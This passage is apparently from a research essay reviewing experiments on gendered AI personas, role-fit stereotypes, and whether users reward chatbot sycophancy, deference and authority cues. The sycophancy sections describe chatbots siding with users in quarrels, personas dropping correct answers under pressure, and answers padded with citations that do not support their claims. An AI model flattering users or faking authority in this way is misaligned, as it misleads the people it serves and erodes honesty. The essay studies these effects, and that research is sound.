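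Pan Am had argued that its passengers valued a service that women performed better and were not thinking in stereotypes. The court answered that even if that were true, the company could not exclude all men for that reason, although it could consider how well each applicant performed that service. A developer could apply the same distinction to assistants by rewarding a reassuring manner but not a female persona as a stand-in for it.

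The airlines had also helped to create the preference they relied on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Male stewardess’ just didn’t fly*, only men served as flight stewards in the early days of commercial aviation. By the 1950s, all the major airlines had turned the job into a woman's job, with businessmen as their main customers. Rival airlines all adopted the same stereotype, which counts against the hope that competition corrects stereotypes. The history also suggests that users may not have preferred female-voiced assistants before companies supplied them.

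The comparison fails on its most important point, because a company that gives its assistant a female voice doesn't turn away any job applicants. Pan Am refused to hire Diaz because he was a man, and Congress had already made that illegal, so he did not have to prove that hiring only women made passengers more sexist. Nobody has an equivalent claim against a persona, so its critics have to show that it harms someone. The test of primary function is also harder to apply to assistants. A soothing manner may be incidental to a coding assistant, but it may be most of the service when an assistant keeps lonely people company.

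UNESCO's fear that assistants strengthen stereotypes is a version of what Fossa and Sucameli call the feedback hypothesis, which holds that if people carry biases from human relations over to machines, they may carry them back in a stronger form. Fossa and Sucameli find the idea plausible enough to take seriously but acknowledge that, to their knowledge, no hard evidence supports it. They also doubt that every use of gender is harmful. They would see no unethical discrimination if a women's sauna chose a female agent for customer service because its customers might be uncomfortable with a male one.

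There is better evidence that people mistreat chatbots. Brahnam and De Angeli analyzed conversation logs in *Gender affordances of conversational agents* (2012) and found that people directed more negative stereotypes, sexual attention and swear words at female-presenting chatbots than at male-presenting ones. According to figures Pinelli and colleagues cite from this work, sexual attention and negative stereotypes made up 18 percent of conversation with female agents, 10 percent with male agents and 2 percent with agents that had no gender. Adewumi and colleagues cite another study, in which an androgynous agent received less abuse than a female one but more than a male one. They ask whether developers should really eliminate female agents or whether users' attitudes need to change instead.

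Abusing a chatbot harms women only if it affects how the user treats them or if they have to read or hear it. Researchers could test for the first effect by randomly assigning people to use a stereotyped assistant or a different one for several months, then comparing how they treat human colleagues or judge job applicants. Without such evidence, the standard of proof should depend on the remedy. A plausible risk may be enough to justify letting users choose among voices, since this hardly burdens them. Developers who train away a manner that many people find helpful should have evidence that somebody else benefits, because those people lose more.

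### Five questions that divide the two sides

1. **Do users reward agents that fit stereotyped roles?** Doubters expect the effect to shrink or change direction in large studies with realistic measures. Their opponents need only a slight leaning, provided it is consistent.
2. **Do users reward deference and displays of authority?** This would matter even if gender played no part.
3. **Does preference-based training pass these rewards on?** Or do pretraining and rewards for accuracy matter more?
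4. **Does product testing pass them on?** A company might keep whichever version users like at first, or it might learn from the users who leave.
5. **Would users endorse these preferences on reflection?** The argument from autonomy is strongest if people would keep the same assistant after learning why they liked it.

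## Whether users reward agents that fit stereotyped roles

People might rate a male-sounding security robot above an identical female-sounding one because they think of security as a man's job, which would be a role-fit effect, or because they rate female agents lower in every job. Some people may also prefer female voices in general, as Amazon and Apple have argued. Role fit would favour an assistant whose apparent gender changes with the task, a general penalty would favour a male persona for every task, and a general preference for female voices would favour a female one for every task.

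A researcher can tell the patterns apart by testing a male and a female agent in two jobs, one that people associate with men and one that they associate with women. Let M be the male agent's average rating minus the female agent's in the masculine job, and let F be the same difference in the feminine job. Then:

general preference for male agents = (M + F) / 2

role-fit effect = (M − F) / 2

Here are some invented results on a seven-point scale:

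| What people do | M | F | General preference for male agents | Role-fit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward role fit only | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mark female agents down in every job | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Prefer female agents in every job | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mark female agents down in masculine jobs only | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |

Many experiments cover only one job. If that job is masculine, the results cannot distinguish three of the four rows, because M is the same in all three.

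Small samples are the other common problem. Psychologists often report the difference between two average ratings as d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means that a random rating of one agent beats a random rating of the other about 55 percent of the time, which is roughly the slight leaning that optimization could enlarge. If each person rates only one agent, a study needs about 1,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Most of the experiments below had fewer than 400, so they can reveal large effects but would often miss small ones.

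### Robots in care and security jobs

The best-known evidence for role fit comes from Tay, Jung and Park (2014), *When stereotypes meet robots*. In a laboratory, 164 people interacted with a robot in either a healthcare or a security role. Its healthcare tasks included taking the participant's temperature, and in the security role it asked for help with an intruder. The robot was called John or Joan and behaved like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants preferred the male robot for security and the female one for healthcare.

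Tay and colleagues found that matching a robot's personality to its job had a stronger effect than matching its gender to its job. People preferred an outgoing healthcare robot and a reserved security robot. A text assistant can convey a personality even when it has no apparent gender, so the personality effect is more likely to apply to it.

The researchers had checked beforehand that people held these stereotypes. In a survey described in Tay (2014), *Understanding the effect of role gender and personality stereotypes on user acceptance*, 198 people had distinct ideas about which gender and personality suited a robot companion, domestic helper, healthcare worker or security guard. The experiment's main weakness is that its 164 participants were split among eight versions of the robot, or about 20 people per version. In a separate experiment, Tay found that 40 people at a university in Singapore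 considered a security robot more useful and acceptable when its gender matched the stereotype. That experiment included only one job, so a general preference for male robots could explain the result equally well.

Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020) showed 150 people videos of a robot presented as male, female or neutral, and asked how far they would trust it to do various jobs. The robot's gender made no significant difference to their trust. How competent they thought it would be at a job predicted their trust better than its gender did.

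The two results may differ because Tay and colleagues measured acceptance of a robot people had just dealt with in person, while Bryant and colleagues measured trust in a robot's competence at jobs people only imagined it doing. Stereotypes about competence have faded more than those about care, so a stereotype might affect which robot people want around more than which one they think can do the work. But both samples were small, so chance could account for much of the difference.

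Other robot experiments that varied the task are no more consistent. Perugia and Lisy describe one by Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel in which people solved stereotypically male or female tasks with a robot. Afterwards, people whose robot did not match the task were more eager to have contact with robots like it, the opposite of what role fit would predict. Neuteboom and de Graaf compared male and female robots on analytical and social tasks and found no significant effects on trust or perceptions of the robots. Forgas-Coll and colleagues found that customers were more willing to use a cooperative female service robot than a competitive male one. Both robots matched a stereotype, but they did no better than robots that mixed the traits. The customers may have liked cooperative robots or female robots, but they did not reward consistency with a stereotype.

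Grassini and Guidi (2026) ran a larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. They showed 329 people a picture of a masculine-looking or feminine-looking robot. Some participants also read that the robot was designed to be decisive and self-confident, or gentle and understanding. Everyone rated how well the robot would suit five stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, and five stereotypically feminine ones, such as caring for a child or preparing meals.

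People considered the masculine-looking robot more suitable for the masculine tasks, but the robot's looks made no difference for the feminine ones. This matches the last row of the table, which reflects partly role fit and partly a general preference for male agents. With their planned sample, Grassini and Guidi had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.37 between the robots, so they could easily have missed a weaker preference for feminine-looking robots in caring jobs.

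Judging that a robot suits a job also differs from approving of how it does the job. People asked about suitability may think about who usually does that job, so the question itself invites a stereotype. Someone whose temperature a robot has just taken can instead judge how well it went. Perugia and Lisy found that the experiments in which a robot's gender affected ratings had mostly used pictures. Companies collect reactions from people who have used an assistant, which is closer to the laboratory experiment with 164 people than to ratings of a picture.

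### Voice assistants

In Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg's study, students rated a male-voiced assistant as more competent than a female-voiced one, but the study did not test role fit. The requests were simple, such as converting centilitres to millilitres or asking Barack Obama's age, and the researchers scripted one wrong answer and one refusal for realism. The gap in competence was medium-sized (d = 0.59), but only 9 students heard the male voice and 14 the female one, and reliably detecting a real effect of that size would take about 90 people. The p-value of 0.09 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction, and it would roughly double in a two-sided test.

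Earlier experiments that varied the task gave mixed results, according to a review by Mahmood and Huang. In one, people trusted a feminine voice more for controlling devices at home and a masculine voice more for controlling them in an office. In another, people preferred a masculine voice for information and a feminine one for social interaction. But people who used Siri to do calculations, look up information and answer humorous questions showed no gender bias on any of these tasks.

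The recent experiment by Videira and DeAndrea is more useful because they tested feminine and masculine assistants on both feminine and masculine tasks. They measured credibility as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Very feminine assistants scored higher than masculine ones on feminine tasks and lower on masculine tasks (first row of the table).

This finding depends on how feminine participants thought an assistant was, which researchers cannot assign at random as they can a voice or a name. Participants who saw an assistant as very feminine may also have been those who think most readily in gender stereotypes, and they might have judged it differently for that reason.

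A feminine agent was at a disadvantage on masculine tasks in experiments by Videira and DeAndrea and by Grassini and Guidi. Similarly, participants in the 1997 Stanford experiment found a female-voiced computer less informative about technology. These three results come from different kinds of agent and different measures, so they are less likely to reflect a quirk of one design. The evidence on feminine tasks is mixed, as a feminine agent had an advantage in only one of the two experiments that tested them.

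### Partners and managers with gender labels

Researchers can use labels to vary an agent's gender without changing anything it says or does. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) did this in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, in which 402 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants saw an icon and a line of text identifying their partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. They then made their own choice and predicted their partner's.

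The prediction reveals why someone defected. A person who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is exploiting that partner, whereas a person who expects the partner to defect may simply be distrustful. When participants defected against a female-labelled partner, 48.6 percent of the defections were exploitation, compared with 18.4 percent for male-labelled partners. These are shares of defections, though, and participants defected much less often against female-labelled partners in the first place. The published percentages work out as follows for every 100 decisions, with human and AI partners combined:

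| Participant's decision | Partner labelled female | Partner labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59 | 40 |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 20 | 11 |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 21 | 49 |

Female-labelled partners thus received both the most cooperation and the most exploitation. Both results follow from participants' expectations. Participants predicted that a female-labelled partner would cooperate 73 percent of the time and a male-labelled one only 40 percent of the time. When they expected cooperation, they exploited it in about 28 percent of cases for either label. They expected women to be more cooperative, in line with the stereotype about communion, and so had more opportunities to exploit them. They do not seem to have been more willing to exploit a cooperative partner because it was female.

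Bazazi and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI and human partners. The only significant difference in cooperation was that participants cooperated less with female-labelled AI than with women. Exploitation also made up a larger share of defections against female-labelled AI than against any other kind of partner. The label changed how participants treated a bot they knew almost nothing else about. Stereotypes probably have more influence in that setting than they do over someone who has just read a useful answer. The game involved no job, so it cannot test role fit, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general penalty for female agents.

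Managing people is traditionally stereotyped as a man's job. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put 556 American adults into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. Each team had a supposed manager, human or AI, presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager awarded an extra £0.50 to the "best player", who was actually chosen at random. Participants rated managers' trustworthiness, competence and fairness from 0 to 10, and said how willing they would be to work with a similar manager.

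Before the award, participants showed no strong preference for any type of manager. Afterwards, winners rated their managers higher than losers did. Winners were more positive about male managers, whether human or AI, while losers were more negative about female managers, especially female AI managers.

The timing matters because users also rate an assistant after it has helped or disappointed them. They might be more likely to withhold a thumbs-up for a correct but unwelcome answer if the assistant sounds female. Asking them beforehand which voice they prefer would not reveal this. However, only a third of participants won an award, and there were six types of manager, so about 31 winners rated each type. Cui and Yasseri also analyzed men and women separately, which leaves about 15 winners per group. They tested only managers, so they could not tell whether people dislike receiving bad news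 from female agents in general or only from female managers.

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at a conference in August 2026, reports a different result. Participants made decisions with a partner whose advice they could accept or ignore. Women influenced them less than men did, but female AI partners influenced them as much as male AI partners and men did. A second experiment compared two types of task and found no effect of the AI's gender on either. Because the same procedure detected a gap between men and women, it should have detected a gap of that size between male and female AI, but it could have missed a smaller one. Participants had advice to judge as well as a label, which may have weakened the label's influence.

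### Why the results are hard to combine

A meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes over many experiments, would be the best way to settle these disagreements. Perugia and Lisy used the simpler method of counting significant results in 35 papers on humanoid robots. Male and female robots differed significantly on 22 of the 132 measures in those papers. If gender had no effect, about 7 measures would have differed by chance at the usual threshold, so the robots' gender probably had real effects.

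Few of those effects resemble approval. The robot's gender made no significant difference to any of the 15 measures of likability, 10 of competence, 8 of acceptance or 3 of credibility. It did affect stereotyping and some behaviour, and the effects on behaviour mostly favoured female robots. People gave them more money, talked to them more and smiled at them more.

A count like this treats a study of 20 people the same as a study of 200. It also provides little evidence about role fit. To assess that, one has to check whether the difference between male and female robots changed with some other factor, which it did on 32 of the 132 measures. On 16 of these, the other factor was the participant's own gender. People responded better to a robot of their own gender on 8 of those measures and to one of the other gender on 8. The remaining 16 measures involved factors as varied as the robot's emotions,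 its apparent age and the task.

Many researchers also failed to check that participants perceived the gender they had in mind. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of the studies it reviewed had varied an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it. Intended and perceived gender can differ a great deal. In an experiment that Perugia and Lisy describe, 73 percent of participants misclassified a robot with a muffled female voice. Seaborn and colleagues note that people may see Pepper, a robot with an ambiguous design, as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West. Even a voice designed to be ambiguous does not seem neutral to everyone. When Mooshammer and Etzrodt played one to some of their 343 participants, ratings were ambiguous on the whole but ranged widely, with some leaning male and others female.

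If participants do not notice an agent's intended gender, an experiment will underestimate the effect of gender. Some of the null results may therefore be due to poor experimental design. But companies also don't control how users perceive the voices and names they choose, so an effect that appears only when people reliably perceive the intended gender may be weak in practice too.

### Age, race and accent

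Much less of this research concerns age. In a 2024 study, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman tested age and gender with 77 adults aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over. Each participant heard four assistants, with younger and older male and female voices, give equivalent advice about whether and where to seek treatment for medical symptoms. Participants trusted the younger male voice significantly more than the younger female voice and the older male voice. The effects were small, and Goodman found no consistent bias by gender or age. If participants had relied on stereotypes about experienced doctors, they would probably have trusted the older male voice most.

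Participants could easily identify a voice's gender but were less certain about its age, so a stronger age cue might have produced a larger effect. Sharing an assistant's gender and age did not make people trust it more. People who felt similar to the assistant did trust it more, but trusting an assistant may also make people feel similar to it.

An experiment with robots suggests that a robot's apparent age and gender can jointly affect whether people take its advice. Perugia and Lisy report that Powers and Kiesler asked people whether they would follow a robot's advice. All of them would follow a childlike male robot, 91 percent would follow an adult male or a childlike female one, and only 50 percent would follow an adult female one. The preference for childlike robots is the opposite of what a stereotype linking age with wisdom would predict. The low figure for the adult female robot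 looks more like a penalty for female authority, but other features of its voice or face could also have put people off.

None of the experiments described here deliberately varied an agent's race or accent, so they support no conclusion about either. Researchers may sometimes have varied skin colour by accident. Perugia and Lisy point out that in two experiments with a projected face, the female version appeared to have whiter skin than the male one. The findings on gender may not apply to ethnicity or accent, because role fit depends on which jobs people associate with a group, and these associations vary between countries.

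### Which pattern has the best support

Role fit has the best support of the three, although the evidence is mixed. The effect appears in experiments on tutoring computers, robots and AI assistants, including some in which people used the agent rather than just looking at it. The most consistent finding is that people think less of feminine agents in jobs they associate with men. The evidence that feminine agents have an advantage in caring jobs is less consistent, and there is little evidence that masculine agents are at a disadvantage there.

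This lopsided version of role fit can look like a general penalty. An assistant that mostly answers technical questions would receive lower ratings with a feminine voice, and a company that looked only at the total would conclude that users prefer men. A true general penalty would also appear in caring jobs. The best evidence for one comes from the losers in the manager experiment, Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg's 23 students and the younger voices in the medical experiment. But people may associate managing a team and giving medical advice with men, and a sample of 23 is too small to be strong evidence. Robots' gender also made no difference on 10 measures of competence, and people cooperated more often with female-labelled partners, which both count against a general penalty.

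A general liking for female voices is the least supported explanation of approval. Videira and DeAndrea looked for an overall preference for female assistants and found none, and none of the 15 likability measures in the robot review showed one either. People do seem to favour female agents in customer service. Perugia and Lisy mention an experiment by Seo in which a female service robot gave customers more pleasure and satisfaction than a male one. But many people associate service with women, so this may also be role fit. Siri and Alexa perform a similar kind of service, so the research that companies cited in defence of female voices could reflect the assistant's role more than the appeal of the voices.

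The size of the role-fit effect is harder to judge than its direction. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an unusually large gap will be statistically significant in a small sample. The true effect is therefore likely to be smaller than the early positive results suggest, and it may be zero for some tasks. Nearly all the experiments also measured ratings on a scale or decisions in a game. A half-point difference in ratings is not enough to work out how often the same person would choose one answer over another when shown both.

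### Do these results apply to text chatbots?

Chatbots' voice modes give users much the same cues as the machines in these experiments, so the findings should apply to them with little adjustment. Written chat gives weaker cues. In Grassini and Guidi's experiment, the pictures made the difference between the masculine and feminine robots hard to miss. In a preliminary test, the two robots scored 6.7 and 1.4 out of 7 for masculinity, respectively.

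Gender cues were less clear in text in the chat experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, even when chatbots were instructed to seem masculine or feminine. Across 5,264 conversations, individual ratings varied so much that neighbouring levels overlapped. Women also rated the less extreme styles as slightly more masculine than men did. An ordinary chatbot has no instruction to seem masculine or feminine, so the cues in its text are probably even weaker.

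This matters because Videira and DeAndrea found the effect of the task among assistants that people saw as very feminine. If role fit depends on a strong impression of gender, an assistant whose text seems nearly neutral will gain or lose little from it. The slight impression that such text does give is masculine, and *Gender and Robots* (2022), a review of 46 experiments up to 2018, found that people also see robots as male by default. A chatbot that seems slightly masculine would mostly avoid the disadvantage that feminine agents face on technical tasks.

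In written chat, users may also find fewer mismatches between topic and apparent gender to penalize. A voice assistant sounds the same when the user moves from football to a friend's divorce, but in text, people partly infer gender from the topic, which may shift the apparent gender towards the one they associate with that topic. One participant thought a model instructed to be "very feminine" was slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of their husband or brother.

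The comments that Fadaei and colleagues collected show that text can suggest more than gender. Participants compared their chat partners to a teenage girl, a "gym bro" and the mother of a young soccer player, all of which combine gender with age or way of life. A user could reward or reject such a character as a whole without generally preferring male or female assistants. To test this, researchers would need to let people use chatbots with different styles for real tasks in several fields, and record which answers they choose and whom the chatbots remind them of.

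## Whether users reward deference and displays of authority

Written answers may give users little idea of a chatbot's gender, but they can still agree or disagree with the user and sound certain or doubtful. Users may reward these qualities whether or not they associate them with a social group.

### Agreement in personal conflicts

The strongest evidence that people reward agreement comes from experiments about quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four cases, forum users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a supportive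 reply from GPT-4o or one that agreed with the forum users.

In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9 percent higher in the first and third experiments and 15 percent higher in the second. In the first and third, they also trusted the supportive model's ability and integrity 6 to 9 percent more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. In the live chats, the gap in quality ratings was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging by the margin of error, that is about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen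 rating of the supportive chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59 percent of the time.

After the live chats, people who had used the supportive chatbot also considered themselves 25 percent more in the right about the quarrel and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where willingness to make amends fell by 21 to 28 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

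The first experiment also compared a neutral, machine-like tone with the warm, casual tone of a close friend. Warmth alone did not significantly affect quality ratings or participants' willingness to return. Participants seem to have rewarded being told they were right more than a friendly tone.

The experiments compared support with condemnation. None included neutral replies, which Cheng and colleagues found readers often took as approval anyway. The supportive chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. When the researchers gave 11 such models 2,000 posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The experiments therefore show that people prefer a chatbot with this usual level of agreement to one that finds fault with them, but not that they would like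 an even more flattering one.

### Whether users want still more agreement

Two later studies included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The larger one, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 1,510 American adults complete decision tasks such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Each person faced ten of 30 tasks and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

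The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats moved the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent expected the decisions to move further apart, as they would have if users had taken the chatbot's support at face value. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

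Sycophancy still had an effect: with the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of considerations supported the user, and the two groups were about as far apart as they would have been without any chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some slant and allow for it, but can't fully correct for an unusually large one. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in decisions more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

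Users did not reward the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but the study covered about 10,000 conversations and would probably have detected an equally small preference for sycophancy. The model mattered more to users, who rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

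Conlon and Schwardmann also found little evidence that people choose when to use AI in ways that would increase the distortion. Participants were keener to consult it on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen on moral ones. They did not favour using it on the tasks where its advice did least to bring decisions closer together. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

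However, few of these tasks put a person's character in question, and most of them paid real money. Someone deciding how to invest has a reason to want good advice, but someone describing a quarrel may mostly want an ally. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm in politics or personal conflicts. They also suggest that if users do not want more sycophancy than they already get, the reason may be that companies have matched the level to users' taste.

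The other study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), directly compared four personas of the same model. An "objective" persona had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. One sycophantic persona had to validate the user mildly, and another had to do so even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions. The researchers first ran the personas through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly challenges the model's answers. Then 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

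| Persona | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings, on five-point scales, do not follow the test scores. People liked the objective persona least and trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26). But they liked the baseline about as much as the persona that abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. With only about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point between the baseline and the sycophantic personas, but their result agrees with the much larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann.

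The policy questions had no agreed answers and participants didn't see the test scores, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. They may also have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed more than the disagreement itself, since its instructions affected both. Participants became less confident in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 percent of those with the baseline, although the overall difference among personas was not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests.

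Critical feedback did not clearly help users either. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader rated their final emails no better. The emails were short complaints about headphones or noisy neighbours, which may have left little room for improvement.

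Together, the three studies suggest that approval rises as an assistant becomes less critical, then levels off at about the agreeableness of current models. If so, optimizing for approval would make a blunt assistant more agreeable but would not keep increasing its flattery. This holds for averages over short conversations, and a minority of users could still want much more flattery.

### Friendly guides and obedient servants

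An assistant can also show deference through encouragement or by presenting itself as a servant. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested a friendly manner in a task that gave the chatbot little occasion to agree with users. Participants imagined arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. A chatbot guided them along the same route in either a warm, encouraging style or a brief, businesslike one. A third group clicked through written directions without a chatbot.

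People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one, and they also did better at finding the embassy with it. Warmth may not explain the better performance, because the friendly chatbot was also instructed to repeat directions when people seemed confused. People given a plain list of directions did better than both chatbot groups. A product test of only the two chatbots would not have shown this, and the friendly one would have won on both satisfaction and success.

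*How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the first, 634 people considered buying a fitness robot presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor. They were most willing to buy the servant, followed closely by the partner, and least willing to buy the competitor. Lee and Shen attribute this to people wanting to feel dominant over their tools, a feeling that a servant protects and a competitor threatens.

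Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, 637 people were shown a programming robot. A rounded design made the competitor much less threatening but made little difference to the servant, which people hardly found threatening to begin with. In the other, 643 people encountered AI products that made either friendly or sarcastic jokes. Sarcasm made the servant much less appealing but barely affected the appeal of the partner, whose teasing people took as banter between equals.

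The exception was highly motivated people, who sought out AI that challenged their abilities. This makes sense for products such as a fitness robot or a chess program, since one that always gives way is useless to someone who wants to improve. A company that optimized for its average customer would overlook these people, although they may be among its most committed users.

Other consumer research also finds advantages in AI that acts like a servant. Mou, Gong and Ding (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, found that people resist AI more when it appears as a substitute, because they feel threatened, and that this effect is smaller when the AI communicates like a servant. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) reports that treating AI as a partner instead of a servant has hidden drawbacks when the service fails, although emphasizing the AI's ability to learn can reduce them.

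These findings bear less directly on training data than the chat experiments do, because shoppers in a simulated store were judging the idea of a servant rather than one they had used for weeks. The word "servant" also covers several qualities that a company could provide separately. An assistant can follow instructions and leave decisions to the user without flattering anyone, and buyers may want this control rather than flattery.

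### Confidence, length and citations

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked crowdworkers to judge the answers and mark their errors. Assertive wording made the crowdworkers less likely to notice factual errors. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores. The models are now out of date, but the main finding is about the human raters.

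In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. Admitting doubt helped these users, but it might also have led them to rate the assistant lower. Reward models also tend to give hedged answers low scores.

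Length can also work as an authority cue. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident when the explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. They also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's actual confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

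The evidence on citations most closely resembles the data companies collect. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues gathered about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI systems that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Because users were not randomly assigned to answers with more or fewer citations, other differences between the answers may explain part of this preference. Citations are also useful to readers who follow the links. But if users reward the number of citations and seldom check them, an assistant can gain approval by adding citations that don't support its claims.

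The votes on search answers are direct evidence of approval. Users' confidence in an answer is only indirect evidence, though people who miss an error are unlikely to mark an assistant down for it. Authority cues have an advantage over flattery because users may recognize and discount flattery, but often can't tell whether an assistant's confidence is justified when they don't know the answer.

### When deference and authority compete

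Deference and displays of authority conflict most clearly in tone, because an assistant can't sound apologetic and commanding in the same sentence. As in the Ulm experiment, the better choice may depend on whether a company measures liking or trust.

An assistant that confirms a user's opinion in the tone of an impartial expert might win approval for both the agreement and the tone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeing with users increased their trust in the model's ability and their willingness to return. Participants often called the supportive model "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser more objective, making them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

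Deference and displays of authority conflict when a user is wrong and the assistant must either give way or hold its position. Naveed and Fain's objective persona, which had to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, earned less approval on questions of opinion. Users seem to like confidence most when it supports their view or when they have no view yet. That would explain why they reward deference in quarrels and political discussions, and displays of expertise in medical questions and web searches. But none of these experiments varied agreement and confidence independently, so this is only a plausible reading of separate results.

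Some evidence suggests that different users prefer different manners. Lee and Park (2026), in *Do AI traits shape value-in-use across the retail customer journey?*, found that signs of competence worked better with shoppers who weighed information carefully, while warmth worked better with those who relied on quick impressions. A thumbs-up takes a second, so it may record quick impressions more often than careful judgements. A deferential assistant would also be a poor fit for Lee and Shen's highly motivated consumers, who wanted a challenge.

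Personal traits mattered less in the experiments on quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that no trait, including age, gender, personality and experience with AI, significantly changed how much agreement raised people's ratings of the model. Derner and colleagues found no significant evidence that men and women responded differently to the friendly and direct chatbots. If most people prefer agreement, their preferences will not cancel out as they might for gendered voices.

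### Where social stereotypes come in

Most of these findings show only that people like agreement, friendliness or signs of expertise. Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, Naveed and Fain, and the studies of confidence, length and citations did not vary the chatbot's apparent gender, age or ethnicity. Derner and colleagues gave both versions of their chatbot the same robot icon, and they analyzed the users' gender, not the chatbot's. None of these studies can show that people reward deference because they associate the assistant with a social group.

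The servant experiments come closer, because people judged the same sarcasm differently depending on the machine's role. That resembles a role-fit effect, but "servant" is a position in a hierarchy, not a social group. A stereotype would be involved if people expected deference because they pictured servants as women or as members of a particular class or ethnic group. Lee and Shen's explanation assumes only that people want to be in charge.

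The best evidence for a link is Mahmood and Huang's finding that men reacted more sociably to an apologetic assistant when its voice was feminine. The Ulm experiment is evidence against a link, because the robot's name and voice made no significant difference. Both studies were too small to settle the question.

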